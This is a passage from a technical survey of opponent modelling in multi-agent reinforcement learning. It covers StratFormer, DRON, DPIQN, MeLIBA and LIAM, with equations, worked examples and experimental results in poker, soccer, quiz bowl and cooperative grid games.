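*StratFormer* (Caen, Winands and Soemers, 2026) trains one neural network both to predict the opponent and to act on the prediction. The network is a transformer, the type used in language models, and its input is the history of up to about 375 hands of Leduc. One output predicts the opponent's next action and another chooses the program's own. The input also includes running counts of how often the opponent has folded, called and raised in five kinds of situation, so the network does not have to derive them.

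Training has two phases. In the modelling phase, the program plays an equilibrium strategy with occasional random actions while the network learns to predict 50 different opponents. In the exploitation phase, the network also learns to imitate a mixture of the equilibrium strategy and the best response to the current opponent. The researchers can compute this best response because they know the opponent's strategy. The weight on equilibrium is 0.35 against a perfect opponent and falls to zero as the opponent's weaknesses grow. This adapts the idea of the restricted Nash response, but the degree of caution depends on how much there is to win rather than on how well the program knows its opponent. During play, the network's only inputs are its own cards, the public card, the betting and any cards shown at earlier showdowns.

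Caen and colleagues tested it on 12 new opponents, made by pushing an equilibrium strategy towards habits such as calling or raising too much. On average it won 0.106 big blinds a hand more than equilibrium play on the same deals. Much of that came from a gain of 0.821 against one wildly aggressive player. The average gain over the other eleven was 0.041, and against four of them it did worse than equilibrium. The largest loss, 0.171, came against a player who called somewhat too often. The researchers suspect that the network bluffed too much against this player, which in Kuhn poker would mean bluffing with a Jack when $\xi$ is above 1/3. Against the equilibrium strategy itself, it did 0.05 worse than equilibrium play would have.

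The prediction task seems to help. When the researchers gave it less weight in the exploitation phase, the average gain fell to 0.061 and play against the equilibrium strategy became much worse. But they ran this comparison on fewer hands and did not try a network without the prediction task, so it is unclear how much an explicit model adds to a network that already receives the opponent's betting frequencies.

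### Naming the opponent or choosing by reward

A program with a library of counter-strategies can identify its opponent and then use the matching response, or it can learn from reward alone which response to use. *Orchestrating Level-K Policies Against Unknown Opponents in Partially-Observable Dynamic Games* (Kalanther, Bharvirkar and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches in a pursuit game. Two pursuers with different cameras try to catch an evader before it crosses a 25-by-25 grid, where obstacles often hide it from view. The researchers built both sides by level-k reasoning. They started with a simple level-0 evader, trained pursuers against it, trained a level-1 evader against simpler pursuers, and so on. This produced nine evaders and nine pursuer policies, one trained as the best response to each evader.

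At every step, a selector uses the history to choose which of the nine pursuer policies acts. One version is a classifier that identifies the evader's level and uses the policy trained against it. The other learns by reinforcement learning which choices lead to captures, without having to identify the evader. The reward-trained selector scored 19.8% higher than a classifier trained on recorded games with fixed pairs of policies, and 11.2% higher than a classifier trained on the games that its own choices produced, even though that second classifier identified the evader more accurately. The paper describes a recurrent memory for the reward-trained selector but not for the classifiers, so if the classifiers had none, memory rather than the training objective may explain part of the gap.

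The pursuer policies were specialised. From the start of a game, each had on average a 32% higher win rate against its own evader than the other policies did. Yet the reward-trained selector chose the matching policy only some of the time, and late in the game no more often than chance. To find out why, Kalanther and colleagues let a classifier play the opening, then revealed the evader's true level and used the matching policy for the rest of the game. The later they revealed it, the lower the return, and after a long enough delay the return was lower than the reward-trained selector's, even though the evader's level was then known with certainty.

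They attribute this to each policy having learned to play from the usual starting positions against one evader. Once other policies have led the game to an unfamiliar position, that policy may no longer be the best choice, even against the evader it was trained to beat. Poker programs largely avoid this problem if they choose a response before each hand, because every hand starts from a new deal.

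The researchers also trained a recurrent policy on reward to control the pursuers directly, without a library or a classifier. It eventually performed about as well as the reward-trained selector, but the selector needed 60% fewer training steps. That figure excludes the 340 million steps used for the level-k policies, which both methods need because the evaders come from the same process.

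## DRON, a value network with an opponent branch

*Opponent Modeling in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (He, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2016) introduced the Deep Reinforcement Opponent Network, or DRON, one of the first systems to combine deep reinforcement learning with opponent modelling. DRON learns its responses and how to choose between them together, in a single neural network. Poker researchers had instead computed their counter-strategies in advance and used a separate bandit algorithm to choose among them during the match. Newer methods have mostly superseded DRON, but many keep its basic layout, in which one part of the network processes the game state and another processes information about the opponent.

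### Values that depend on the opponent

DRON builds on Q-learning. A Q-value, $Q(s,a)$, is the return an agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and plays as well as possible afterwards. An agent with accurate Q-values only has to pick the action with the highest Q-value. Q-learning estimates these values by trial and error, moving the estimate of $Q(s,a)$ after each step towards $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$, the reward received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. Most games have too many states for a table of estimates, so a deep Q-network (DQN) computes the estimates with a neural network trained on randomly sampled steps from past play.

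Against an opponent with a fixed policy $\pi_{-i}$, the best attainable Q-values satisfy

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s) \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, a, a_{-i}) \left[ R(s, a, a_{-i}, s') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') \right].$$

A different opponent changes the probabilities in the first sum and may change which action is best. In the last round of the matching game, for example, a network that receives only the state cannot distinguish an A-type from a B-type, so it learns a value of 0.5 for both actions.

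### Joining the two branches

DRON's state branch turns the state into a vector $h^s$. Its opponent branch computes a vector $h^o$ from numerical features that summarise the opponent's behaviour so far. He et al. tried two ways of combining these vectors. DRON-concat joins them end to end and feeds the result to further layers, which have to learn how the opponent's behaviour changes the value of each action.

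DRON-MoE uses a mixture of experts. Each expert is a small network that computes a full set of Q-values from $h^s$. A gate reads only $h^o$ and gives expert $k$ a weight $w_k$. The weights are positive and add up to 1, and the final value of an action is the weighted average

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_k w_k\, Q_k(s,a).$$

Suppose there are two experts. Expert 1 values actions $a$ and $b$ at 1 and 0, while expert 2 values them at 0 and 2. The agent's choice then depends on the gate:

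| Weight on expert 1 | Weight on expert 2 | Value of $a$ | Value of $b$ | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | $a$ |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.4 | $b$ |

The agent switches to $b$ when the weight on expert 1 falls below two thirds. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, for example, $a$ is worth 0.6 and $b$ is worth 0.8. The agent plays $b$ because expert 2 predicts a larger reward, whereas it would play $a$ if it followed only the expert with the larger weight.

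The experts and the gate learn together from errors in the final Q-value. He et al. do not assign experts to particular opponents, and any specialisation develops because it reduces those errors. Nothing in the training makes the gate's weights accurate probabilities, although they look like a belief over opponent types.

He and colleagues also tested versions with an extra output that predicts something about the opponent from $h^o$. Training on its errors adjusts the same branch that the Q-values depend on. One target was the opponent's next action, which requires a record of the opponent's action at each training step. The other was the opponent's strategy type, which requires someone to define the types and label every opponent in the training data. The agent needs neither label during play. Adding either target turns the branch from an implicit opponent model into an explicit one.

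### Soccer against two scripted opponents

He and colleagues first tested DRON in a simple soccer game on a six-by-nine grid. Each player can step in four directions or stand still, and the player with the ball loses it if both try to enter the same square. A player wins by carrying the ball into the opponent's goal, and the game is a draw if neither scores within 100 steps. The scripted opponent had two policies, one offensive and one defensive, and before each game it picked one at random to use throughout. Against a player moving at random, the offensive policy won 99.86% of games, while the defensive policy won 31.8% and drew 58.4%.

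The opponent features included how often the opponent had approached the agent, avoided it, headed for either goal or stood still. They also included the opponent's latest move and how often the agent had lost the ball to the opponent. The baseline DQN received only the current state, which consisted of the players' positions, the field layout and who had the ball. Over the last ten rounds of testing, of 5,000 games each, the average reward was 0.616 for the DQN, 0.660 for DRON-concat and 0.675 for DRON-MoE. The extra prediction targets raised DRON-concat's score to about 0.67 but slightly lowered DRON-MoE's.

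He et al. also tested the agents against each mode separately, and added two DQNs, each trained against only one mode. The last column is the average when both modes are equally likely.

| Agent | Against offensive mode | Against defensive mode | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN trained against offensive mode | 0.897 | 0.480 | 0.689 |
| DQN trained against defensive mode | −0.272 | 0.504 | 0.116 |
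| DQN trained against both | 0.811 | 0.498 | 0.655 |
| DRON-concat | 0.875 | 0.493 | 0.684 |
| DRON-MoE | 0.870 | 0.486 | 0.678 |

He and colleagues point out that the DQN trained against both modes lost considerable reward against the offensive one, while DRON stayed close to the best score against each. But the DQN trained only against the offensive mode did as well on average as either version of DRON, without any opponent features. An agent that always knew the mode and used the matching DQN would average only 0.70. Identifying the opponent therefore adds about 0.01 to the average reward in this game, too little to explain DRON's lead over the DQN trained against both. The opponent features may instead have helped DRON learn from a mixture of games.

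### Quiz bowl against recorded people

Quiz bowl, a trivia game, gives an agent more reason to adapt. Players hear a question that starts with obscure clues and ends with easy ones, and whoever buzzes first may answer. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 5. Waiting improves the agent's chance of being right but risks letting the opponent answer first. He and colleagues trained one network to guess the answer, so the reinforcement learner only had to choose between buzzing and waiting after each word. The opponents' buzzes came from game logs of real people, covering 3,610 players and 37,700 questions. These opponents were also fixed, because recorded players cannot react to the agent.

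The opponent features were how many questions the person had answered, how early they buzzed on average and how often they were wrong. One baseline was again a DQN without these features. A second, DQN-self, ignored opponents altogether and learned to buzz as soon as its answer was likely to be right. The table gives the average reward per question, with opponents grouped by how much of the question they usually heard before buzzing.

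| Opponent buzzes in | DRON-concat | DRON-MoE | DQN | DQN-self |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first quarter | −0.86 | −0.46 | −0.72 | −0.46 |
| second quarter | 1.65 | 1.92 | 1.67 | 1.48 |
| third quarter | −1.35 | −1.44 | −2.33 | −2.76 |
| last quarter | 0.81 | 0.56 | −1.01 | −1.97 |
| all opponents | 1.04 | 1.29 | 0.95 | 0.80 |

Most opponents buzzed in the second quarter, and the DQN learned a timing that suited them, so it rushed against slower players. Against the slowest group, it buzzed too early with a wrong answer 30% of the time, compared with 22% for DRON-MoE and 19% for DRON-concat. On one sample question, DRON-MoE nearly always buzzed just before its opponent did, but waited for more clues if the opponent had already answered wrongly.

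The prediction targets again had mixed effects. Predicting the opponent's buzz raised DRON-concat's score from 1.04 to 1.34, the highest of any version, but lowered DRON-MoE's from 1.29 to 1.00. Predicting which of four speed groups the opponent belonged to raised DRON-concat's score to 1.25 and did not change DRON-MoE's. He and colleagues suggest that the gate may already sort opponents in a way that need not match the labels. They conclude that explicit modelling brought only limited improvement.

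DRON received a ready-made summary of the opponent's past behaviour, while neither baseline had any record of it. The quiz-bowl results are good evidence that such a record is useful, but they don't show whether a recurrent network trained on reward alone could have remembered enough. An anonymous reviewer for ICML, the machine-learning conference that published the paper, also worried that scores varied widely during training, so a significant lead in one round of testing might disappear in the next.

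### The cost of hand-made features

DRON needs its opponent features during play as well as in training. In soccer the agent has to see what the opponent does, and in quiz bowl it needs the human opponent's playing record. Papoudakis and colleagues designed LIAM to avoid needing opponent information during play.

Someone also has to decide which features matter. The version reviewed for ICML sorted the soccer opponent's moves into four kinds, none of which covered avoiding the agent. One reviewer pointed out that the scripted opponent sometimes avoided the agent, and that this might indicate its defensive mode. The published version has five kinds. The reviewer also could not tell whether the move counts restarted with each game. If they did not, they would mix behaviour from both modes.

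Later researchers have used DRON as a baseline, with varying results. Yang, Hao and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Efficient Detection and Optimal Response against Sophisticated Opponents*, tested it in soccer against an opponent that switched among six scripted policies, keeping each for many games. DRON won 76.5% of games. Three methods that trained a separate response to each policy and chose among the responses by Bayesian inference won between 98% and 99.5%. Yang and colleagues attribute the gap to DRON's joint training, which does not guarantee a good response to any particular opponent. DRON also failed when the opponent switched to a seventh policy, and they attribute this to its fixed number of experts. The methods that recovered had the added advantage of training a new response once they started losing.

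Jing, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Offline Opponent Modeling with In-Context Learning*, retrained both DRON designs on recorded games and compared them with LIAM and MeLIBA, using the same kind of network for all four. In one soccer test against opponent policies seen in training, both DRON designs scored 0.15, LIAM 0.43 and MeLIBA 0.38. In a three-player game, DRON-MoE did better than LIAM against seen policies (94.2 to 83.6) but much worse against unseen ones (20.5 to 60.5).

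### Learning the features from images

He and colleagues suggested replacing the hand-made features with a recurrent network that takes the opponent's raw actions as input. *A Deep Policy Inference Q-Network for Multi-Agent Systems* (Hong, Su and colleagues, 2017) describes a network, DPIQN, that learns its features from images instead. Its input is the last 12 images of a soccer field much like the one DRON played on. After some shared layers, one branch learns to predict the opponent's next action. The network multiplies an intermediate vector from this branch, element by element, with the vector in the Q-value branch. Training requires the opponent's actual actions as targets. During play, the network needs only the images, which must show the whole field.

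Two errors drive the training: $L_Q$, the error in the Q-values, and $L_{PI}$, the error in predicting the opponent's action. Hong and colleagues combine them as

$$L = \frac{1}{\sqrt{L_{PI}}}\, L_Q + L_{PI}.$$

With five possible actions, random guessing gives $L_{PI} \approx 1.6$, so $L_Q$ has a weight of about 0.8. If $L_{PI}$ falls to 0.04, the weight rises to 5. Training therefore emphasizes predicting the opponent early on and learning the network's own Q-values later.

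Against an opponent that chose an offensive or defensive mode for each game, DPIQN's average reward was 0.999. A DQN trained on the same games scored −0.063, and a recurrent DQN scored 0.028. These baselines were weak, since a DQN trained only against the offensive mode scored 0.312 on the same mixture. When Hong and colleagues removed the prediction error from DPIQN's training, it reached the same final average reward, but more slowly. Prediction therefore sped up learning but does not explain DPIQN's final advantage over DQN, which may come from the way its branches combine.

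DPIQN also performed fairly well when the opponent changed mode every four to ten steps, averaging 0.909. In two-against-two games, the results were unclear about which players are worth modelling. DPIQN scored 0.761 when it modelled all three other players and 0.233 when it modelled only its teammate, but a recurrent version did best when it modelled only the teammate, scoring 0.854.

Later systems reused parts of both networks. *Double Deep Q-Learning in Opponent Modeling* (2022) combines DRON's experts and gate with double Q-learning, which corrects a tendency to overestimate Q-values. *BRExIt* (Hernandez, Baier and Kaisers, 2022) adds DPIQN's prediction task and adaptive weight to a Connect Four program that learns with the help of tree search. The program also uses opponent models in its search, and it learned to play better against fixed opponents than a version without them given the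 same computing time. Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues object that DRON is tied to DQN, and their MIX uses a gate to combine embeddings instead of Q-values.

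## MeLIBA, a policy that acts on its belief about the other player

The weights from DRON's gate only resemble a belief over opponent types, whereas interactive Bayesian reinforcement learning uses an actual belief. The controlled agent starts with a prior over the other player's possible policies, updates it whenever the other player acts, and chooses actions that maximise its expected return under that belief. Chalkiadakis and Boutilier (2003) set out the approach in *Coordination in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, but computing the exact solution is feasible only in very small games. Zintgraf, Devlin and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Interactive Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Meta-Learning*, therefore train one neural network to approximate the belief and another to act on it. They call the system MeLIBA, for Meta Learning Interactive Bayesian Agents.

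### Making the belief part of the state

If the controlled agent sees the state $s$ and the other player's action $a_{-i}$, it can update its belief $b$ to $b'$ by Bayes' rule using only $\pi_k(a_{-i} \mid s)$, the probability that each policy $k$ gives to that action. The probability of the next state does not matter because, given $s$ and both players' actions, it is the same for every $k$. If the other player's policy depends on earlier events, $s$ has to include them.

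The agent can now treat the pair $(s, b)$ as its state. The best expected return from that pair satisfies

$$V(s,b) = \max_{a} \sum_{a_{-i}} P(a_{-i} \mid s, b)\left[R(s,a,a_{-i}) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, a, a_{-i})\, V(s', b')\right].$$

Here $P(a_{-i} \mid s, b)$ is the average of the policies' action probabilities, weighted by the belief. The equation resembles the one for Q-values against a known opponent, except that the future value also depends on the updated belief. An action can therefore be worth taking because it leads to a situation where the other player will reveal something useful. A policy that achieves $V$ is called Bayes-optimal, meaning that no other policy with the same information gets a higher return on average over the prior.

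### When finding out is worth the price

In the matching game, an agent that sees neither its partner's choices nor its own rewards never learns its partner's type, and it earns 0.5 a round on average. Suppose it can use a probe that reveals the type but reduces its total reward by 1, after which it averages 0.8 a round. Probing then gains 1.7 on average with nine rounds left, but loses 0.1 with three. The benefit also depends on the prior. If 90% of partners are A-types, an agent that always plays A already averages 0.74 a round, and probing lowers its expected total reward even with nine rounds left.

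| Share of A-types | Rounds left | Expected total without the probe | Expected total with the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9 | 4.5 | 6.2 |
| 50% | 3 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 90% | 9 | 6.7 | 6.2 |

An agent that guesses a type and plays the best response to it would never use the probe, because the best response is to play A against an A-type and B against a B-type. Thompson sampling, one of the methods Southey and colleagues used in poker, has this weakness. The weakness matters less in poker, where most hands reveal something about the opponent however the program plays.

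*VariBAD* (Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues, 2019) shows the difference in a game without other players. An agent has to find a hidden goal on a grid in episodes of 15 steps, and the goal stays in the same place across episodes. A Bayes-optimal agent searches the possible squares systematically, and from the second episode it does as well as an agent that knew the goal from the start. An agent that repeatedly picks a possible square at random and walks straight to it keeps crossing squares it has already ruled out, and it needs six episodes to match the Bayes-optimal agent. VariBAD, the single-agent forerunner of MeLIBA, matched it by the third episode.

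### Why the exact solution is out of reach

One round of the matching game has two possible plans, A and B. A plan for two rounds also needs a reply to each of the partner's possible first moves, which makes eight plans. There are 128 plans for three rounds and more than two billion for five. The matching game can be simplified because only the difference between the numbers of As and Bs matters, but most games have no such shortcut. *A General Framework for Interacting Bayes-Optimally with Self-Interested Agents* (Hoang and Low, 2013) shows that the number of functions an exact method must store also grows doubly exponentially with the number of steps it looks ahead. The belief update can be a problem too, because if the possible policies form a continuous range instead of a short list, the sum in Bayes' rule becomes an integral that often has no practical solution.

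Chalkiadakis and Boutilier approximated the solution by looking only one step ahead, or by estimating how much the agent would gain from learning an action's true value. Their agents were also uncertain about the game's rewards and transitions. In one test, two players earned 10 if they chose the same risky action, lost 20 if they chose different risky actions, and earned 2 if they both chose a safe action. Several other learning methods, designed to reach the best outcome, did so in nearly all of 30 runs. The two Bayesian versions reached it in only 25 and 14 runs, but collected more discounted reward because they lost less reward to mistakes while learning. Both players were learning in these tests, so the results do not measure performance against fixed policies.

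Hoang and Low tested their method against fixed behaviour in a simulation where their car had to cross an intersection as another car approached. Four unknown numbers described the other driver: acceleration, braking, reaction time and how imperfectly the driver followed the rule. The controlled car lost 1 per time step, earned 50 for crossing and lost 250 for a collision. The method ran in polynomial time because it solved only for a sample of the beliefs that might arise. Over 100 randomly chosen drivers, it closed about half the gap between a car that assumed an average driver and one given the four numbers in advance. They attribute most of the remaining gap to the opening seconds, when their car drove slowly until it had learned enough about the other driver. The game had only 900 states, and someone had to supply the four-number model of a driver.

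### Character and state of mind

MeLIBA describes each other player by a few numbers that it learns to infer, so it needs neither a list of policies nor a hand-made model. These numbers are called latent variables because nobody observes them directly. One group, $m$, represents the player's character, which lasts for the whole game, and the other, $m_t$, represents its mental state at step $t$, which can change during the game. For a tit-for-tat player, the character would be the rule of copying its opponent's last move, and the mental state would be the move it is about to copy.

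Zintgraf and colleagues took this division from *Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018), which introduced ToMnet, a network that predicts other agents' behaviour from observations of them. One part of ToMnet summarises an agent's past episodes as its character. A second part estimates the agent's mental state from the current episode so far, and a third uses both to predict, for example, the agent's next move or which object it will pick up.

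In the simplest test, each agent moved around a grid by choosing among five actions with its own fixed probabilities. ToMnet learned to predict these agents almost as well as exact Bayesian inference. How much it learned from one action depended on the population it had trained on. If nearly every agent strongly prefers a single action, then by Bayes' rule an agent has a 96% chance of repeating the first action it shows. In the most varied population that Rabinowitz and colleagues used, the chance is 25%, compared with 20% for a blind guess. ToMnet also learned to predict agents that acted on false beliefs, for example about where an object was. But ToMnet only observes, so it never has to choose an action or account for how that action might affect the agent it is watching.

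### From observed actions to a policy

MeLIBA's encoder is a recurrent network. At each step it takes in the state, every player's action and the controlled agent's reward, and outputs a mean and a variance for each latent variable. These define a normal distribution, which is the agent's belief. Every game starts with means of 0 and variances of 1. The network estimates the character $m$ in an early layer and the mental state $m_t$ in a deeper one, so the mental state can depend on the character.

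The decoder takes the state and a sample of $m$ and $m_t$ from this belief, and predicts the other player's actions. It is also recurrent, so it can carry the mental state forward when it predicts later steps. With several other players, the same decoder predicts each player's actions separately, using that player's own latent variables.

Training aims to maximise

$$J + \lambda \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \Big( \mathbb{E}_{q_t}\left[\log g_t\right] - \mathrm{KL}\left(q_t \,\|\, q_{t-1}\right) \Big),$$

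where $J$ is the controlled agent's expected return, averaged over the prior, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the rest. The encoder's belief at step $t$ is $q_t$, and $g_t$ is the probability that the decoder assigns to what the other players do in the remainder of the game. Training uses recorded games, so these later actions are available as targets. The term $\mathbb{E}_{q_t}[\log g_t]$ rewards beliefs that lead to good predictions. Since the targets lie in the future, the encoder has to retain whatever will help to predict the player's later behaviour.

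The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new belief differs from the previous one. It discourages changes that do little to improve the predictions. Moving one latent variable from its starting point to a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 gives a divergence of 0.82. At full weight, this change improves the objective only if it makes the recorded actions more than 2.3 times as likely. Zintgraf and colleagues used a weight of 0.05 in their experiments, which lowers the required increase in likelihood to about 4%.

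The formula combines return and prediction, but training alternates between them. The prediction terms train the encoder and decoder, while the return trains only the policy. In DRON, errors in the Q-values also adjusted the opponent branch. MeLIBA's encoder receives no such signal, so it learns to keep information that predicts the other player, whether or not that information helps to earn reward. This makes the experiments a cleaner test of whether prediction alone produces a useful model.

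The policy receives the state and the belief's means and variances. It learns by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm that changes a policy in small steps. The variances let the policy act differently when the belief is uncertain. In the matching game, for example, the encoder might place A-types near −1 and B-types near +1. Before the first round, the mean would be about 0 and the variance large. A single sample from that belief could land near −1, as would a sample from a confident belief that the partner is an A-type. A policy that received only the sample could not determine whether a probe was worthwhile. The policy would also need to know how many rounds were left in order to stop probing near the end of the game.

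Training is not guaranteed to find the Bayes-optimal policy. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that no one has demonstrated or proved that VariBAD is Bayes-optimal on more complex sets of tasks. MeLIBA applies the same basic design to a harder inference problem.

### Thirteen rounds of chicken

Zintgraf and colleagues first tested MeLIBA in the game of chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other. If both swerve, each earns 1. If only one swerves, that driver earns 0 and the other earns 8. If neither swerves, each loses 1. The opponent followed one of three hand-written policies, which swerved after the learner had swerved one, two or three times in a row. The learner played 13 rounds without being told which policy the opponent was using.

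The best approach is to swerve until the opponent does too, which reveals the opponent's policy. The learner then swerves just often enough to make the opponent swerve again, and then goes straight and collects 8.

| Opponent swerves after | Learner's repeating pattern | Best total over 13 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 swerve | swerve, straight | 49 |
| 2 swerves | swerve twice, then straight | 33 |
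| 3 swerves | swerve three times, then straight | 25 |

A learner that knew the opponent's policy from the start could not beat these totals. Patterns of two, three and four rounds all fit exactly into 12 rounds, leaving one round to spare. The most this learner can earn in the spare round is 1, by swerving together with the opponent, and a learner that doesn't know the policy earns the same 1 in the round that reveals it. Because a learner loses no reward by finding out the policy, the game tests whether an agent can remember what it has seen and time its moves, but not whether it will give up reward for information.

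MeLIBA and RL², a recurrent policy trained on reward alone, both quickly learned the best strategy. A policy trained to do well on average, without adapting, could not solve the game. MeLIBA used only one number each to represent the opponent's character and mental state. The character variable separated the three opponents within a round or two, and its uncertainty fell with more observations. The mental-state variable came to track the number of swerves.

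Removing both the mental-state variable and the decoder's memory lowered the return because the decoder could no longer represent an opponent that keeps count. A version with only the mental-state variable still solved the game, as did one that kept both variables but did not separate them in the network's layers. So the division into character and mental state was not necessary for a good return, though it made the model easier to interpret.

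LIOM, a method by Papoudakis and Albrecht, who also worked on LIAM, did much worse. It has one lasting set of latent variables and gives the policy a sample from the belief. The MeLIBA version without a mental state has the same limited model of the opponent but gives its policy the belief's mean and variance, and it did far better. This is evidence against using samples, though the reason is less clear. A single sample doesn't show how uncertain the belief is, and sampling also adds noise to the policy's input, which the researchers think made training unstable. Adding latent variables and using the reward to train the encoder each helped LIOM somewhat, but it still did not solve the game.

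### Sharing coins with an unknown partner

The second test, Treasure Hunt, was a cooperative game on a ten-by-ten grid. Two agents had 100 steps to collect coloured coins and take them to the bank of the matching colour. The reward was 0.1 for picking up a coin, 1 for delivering it to the right bank and −1 for delivering it to the wrong one. Two of the three hand-written partners each collected a single colour, and the third alternated between colours. A partner waited if no coin of its current colour was available, so the learner did best by working out that colour and collecting the others. Each agent trained for 25 million steps, and the scores are averages over three training runs.

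| Agent | What the policy receives about its partner | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| MeLIBA | means and variances for character and mental state | 10.1 |
| MeLIBA without mental state | means and variances for character | 10.0 |
| LIOM | a sample of the lasting variables | 10.2 |
| RL² | its own memory, trained on reward | 7.7 |
| Average policy | nothing that lets it adapt | 1.3 |

The three agents that learned to predict their partner's actions did equally well. All clearly beat RL², by about 2.4, which is worth roughly two extra coins delivered per game. Zintgraf and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to identify the partner from each agent's internal state. It was accurate for MeLIBA but only partly successful for RL², although it improved over the course of a game. They argue that reward is a weak guide to the partner's type in this game because it depends on the partner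 only indirectly.

Neither of MeLIBA's distinctive features made a difference here. The version without a mental state coped with the alternating partner, probably because its encoder could update the variable meant to be lasting after each coin. Passing a sample to the policy did no harm either. The benefit came from learning to predict, which LIOM does as well. Both games tested the agents only with the hand-written players they had trained with, so the results don't show how the agents would handle unseen policies. On a wider set of partners, *JaxAHT* (2026) found that MeLIBA clearly beat ordinary PPO in the cooking game Overcooked, did no better in foraging, and did much worse in a small version of the card game Hanabi.

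### The need to see the other player

MeLIBA does not need labels for the other players' policies or hand-made features like DRON's, but it does need a supply of players to train with. Its encoder also needs access to the full state and every other player's actions, during both training and play. Zintgraf and colleagues leave removing this requirement to future work.

An agent can sometimes form a belief without such a clear view. *RecBayes* (2025) describes an earlier method in which an agent identifies its team and task from only its own observations and actions. The method needs a complete model of every candidate team and task in advance, including how each team behaves and what the agent would observe.

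### A world model with a place for the teammate

A world model is a network that learns to predict how an agent's surroundings will change. The agent can then practise in imagined games, so it needs less real experience. World models usually represent everything in a single set of latent variables, which mixes up a teammate's habits with the physics of the game. Leroy-Stone (2026), in *Dreaming of Others*, proposes dividing the variables into two parts. One part represents the environment and has to reconstruct what the agent observes. The other represents the teammate and has to predict its next action.

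MeLIBA's decoder predicts only the other players' actions, and its policy learns only from games it has played. In Leroy-Stone's design, the agent could also imagine a game, sample a different value for the latent variable that represents its teammate, and practise the same situation with a different kind of partner. The design's training objective has two terms similar to MeLIBA's, one for predicting the teammate's action and one that keeps the latent variable from changing abruptly. During actual play, the agent would still need to observe its teammate's actions.

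Leroy-Stone reports no experiments and only proposes tests in simple particle worlds, Overcooked and the Melting Pot collection of social games. These tests would need to show whether the two parts stay separate. An agent's observations often include its teammate, so the environment variables may have to represent the teammate's position and movements, and nothing in the proposed objective stops them from also storing the teammate's habits.

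## How LIAM trains on the other players' data and acts without it

MeLIBA has to see the full state and every other player's actions while it plays. Many agents can't do this. They may see only part of their surroundings, have no reliable way to communicate with the others, and not know what the others can perceive. In 2021, Papoudakis and colleagues asked whether an agent can still model other players effectively if it has only its own observations and actions during play. Their system, Local Information Agent Modelling (LIAM), uses the other players' observations and actions as training targets. A network learns to infer them from the controlled agent's own history, so LIAM doesn't need the other players' data during play.

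### A game in which nobody sees their own colour

One of the test games, double speaker-listener, shows why this is useful. Two agents move around an area with three landmarks. Each agent and each landmark is red, green or blue, and each agent should go to the landmark of its own colour. But each agent can see the other's colour and not its own, so each has to tell the other where to go. At every step, each agent moves and sends a message of five numbers. Both receive the same reward, which is higher the closer they are, on average, to the right landmarks.

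The controlled agent's partner follows one of ten fixed policies. Each policy has its own code for the colours, so a message that means red from one partner may mean blue from another. The partners also differ in how they respond to messages, because they learned to navigate in separately trained pairs.

The controlled agent observes the landmarks' positions, its partner's position and colour, and the latest message. It does not observe its own colour, but its partner observes the controlled agent's colour. To predict the partner's observation, a network must therefore infer the controlled agent's colour.

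### One round of training

LIAM has an encoder, a decoder and a policy. The superscript 1 marks the controlled agent's data and −1 marks the data of all the other players together. Training repeats these steps:

1. At the start of an episode, the program draws a fixed policy for the modelled agent and clears the encoder's memory.
2. At step $t$, the encoder takes in the controlled agent's observation $o_t^1$ and its previous action $a_{t-1}^1$. It combines them with what it remembers and produces an embedding $z_t$.
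3. The policy reads $o_t^1$ and $z_t$ and chooses an action. The modelled agent chooses its own action from its own observation, and the game moves on.
4. At regular intervals, the decoder turns the stored embeddings into predictions of the modelled agent's observation and action at each step. The program compares them with what really happened and adjusts the encoder and decoder to reduce the error.
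5. The program then uses the rewards to update the policy.

Ten copies of the game run in parallel, so each update can draw on games with several different partners. Training took 40 million steps in double speaker-listener and 10 million in each of the other two test games.

After training, the researchers discard the decoder. In play, the agent repeats only the second and third steps, and its networks no longer change. It adapts to a new partner entirely through the memory of its encoder, which is an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network. The policy has no memory, so it gets information about earlier time steps only through the embedding.

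### Scoring the predictions

The encoder and decoder train together to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{ED} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\Big[\big(f^{o}(z_t) - o_t^{-1}\big)^2 - \log f^{\pi}(a_t^{-1} \mid z_t)\Big].$$

Here $f^{o}(z_t)$ is the decoder's prediction of the modelled agent's observation, and $f^{\pi}(a_t^{-1} \mid z_t)$ is the decoder's probability for the action the modelled agent took. The squared term is the sum of the squared errors over all the numbers in the observation.

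Suppose that the controlled agent is green. Its partner's observation then contains the numbers (0, 1, 0), for red, green and blue. If the decoder predicts (0.2, 0.7, 0.1), the error is $0.2^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.14$. If the decoder also gave the partner's actual action a probability of 0.5, that adds $-\log 0.5 = 0.69$, for a total of 0.83. Other predictions of the colour would cost more:

| Predicted red, green and blue | Cost if the agent is green |
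|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.7, 0.1 | 0.14 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 2.00 |

Confident mistakes add heavily to the loss, so an uncertain decoder does best to spread its probability over the possible outcomes. With squared errors, it minimises its expected loss by predicting each colour at its actual probability given the agent's history. The same holds for the action term. In the matching game, after a partner has played A once, the best prediction gives A a probability of 0.68, which matches Bayes' rule. MeLIBA's encoder outputs a variance to represent its uncertainty. LIAM's embedding is a single vector without a variance, but it must still carry some information about uncertainty for the decoder to predict these probabilities well.

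The loss usually cannot fall to zero. An A-type plays A 80% of the time, so even a decoder given the type has an average action-prediction loss of 0.50 per round, compared with 0.69 for a decoder without any information.

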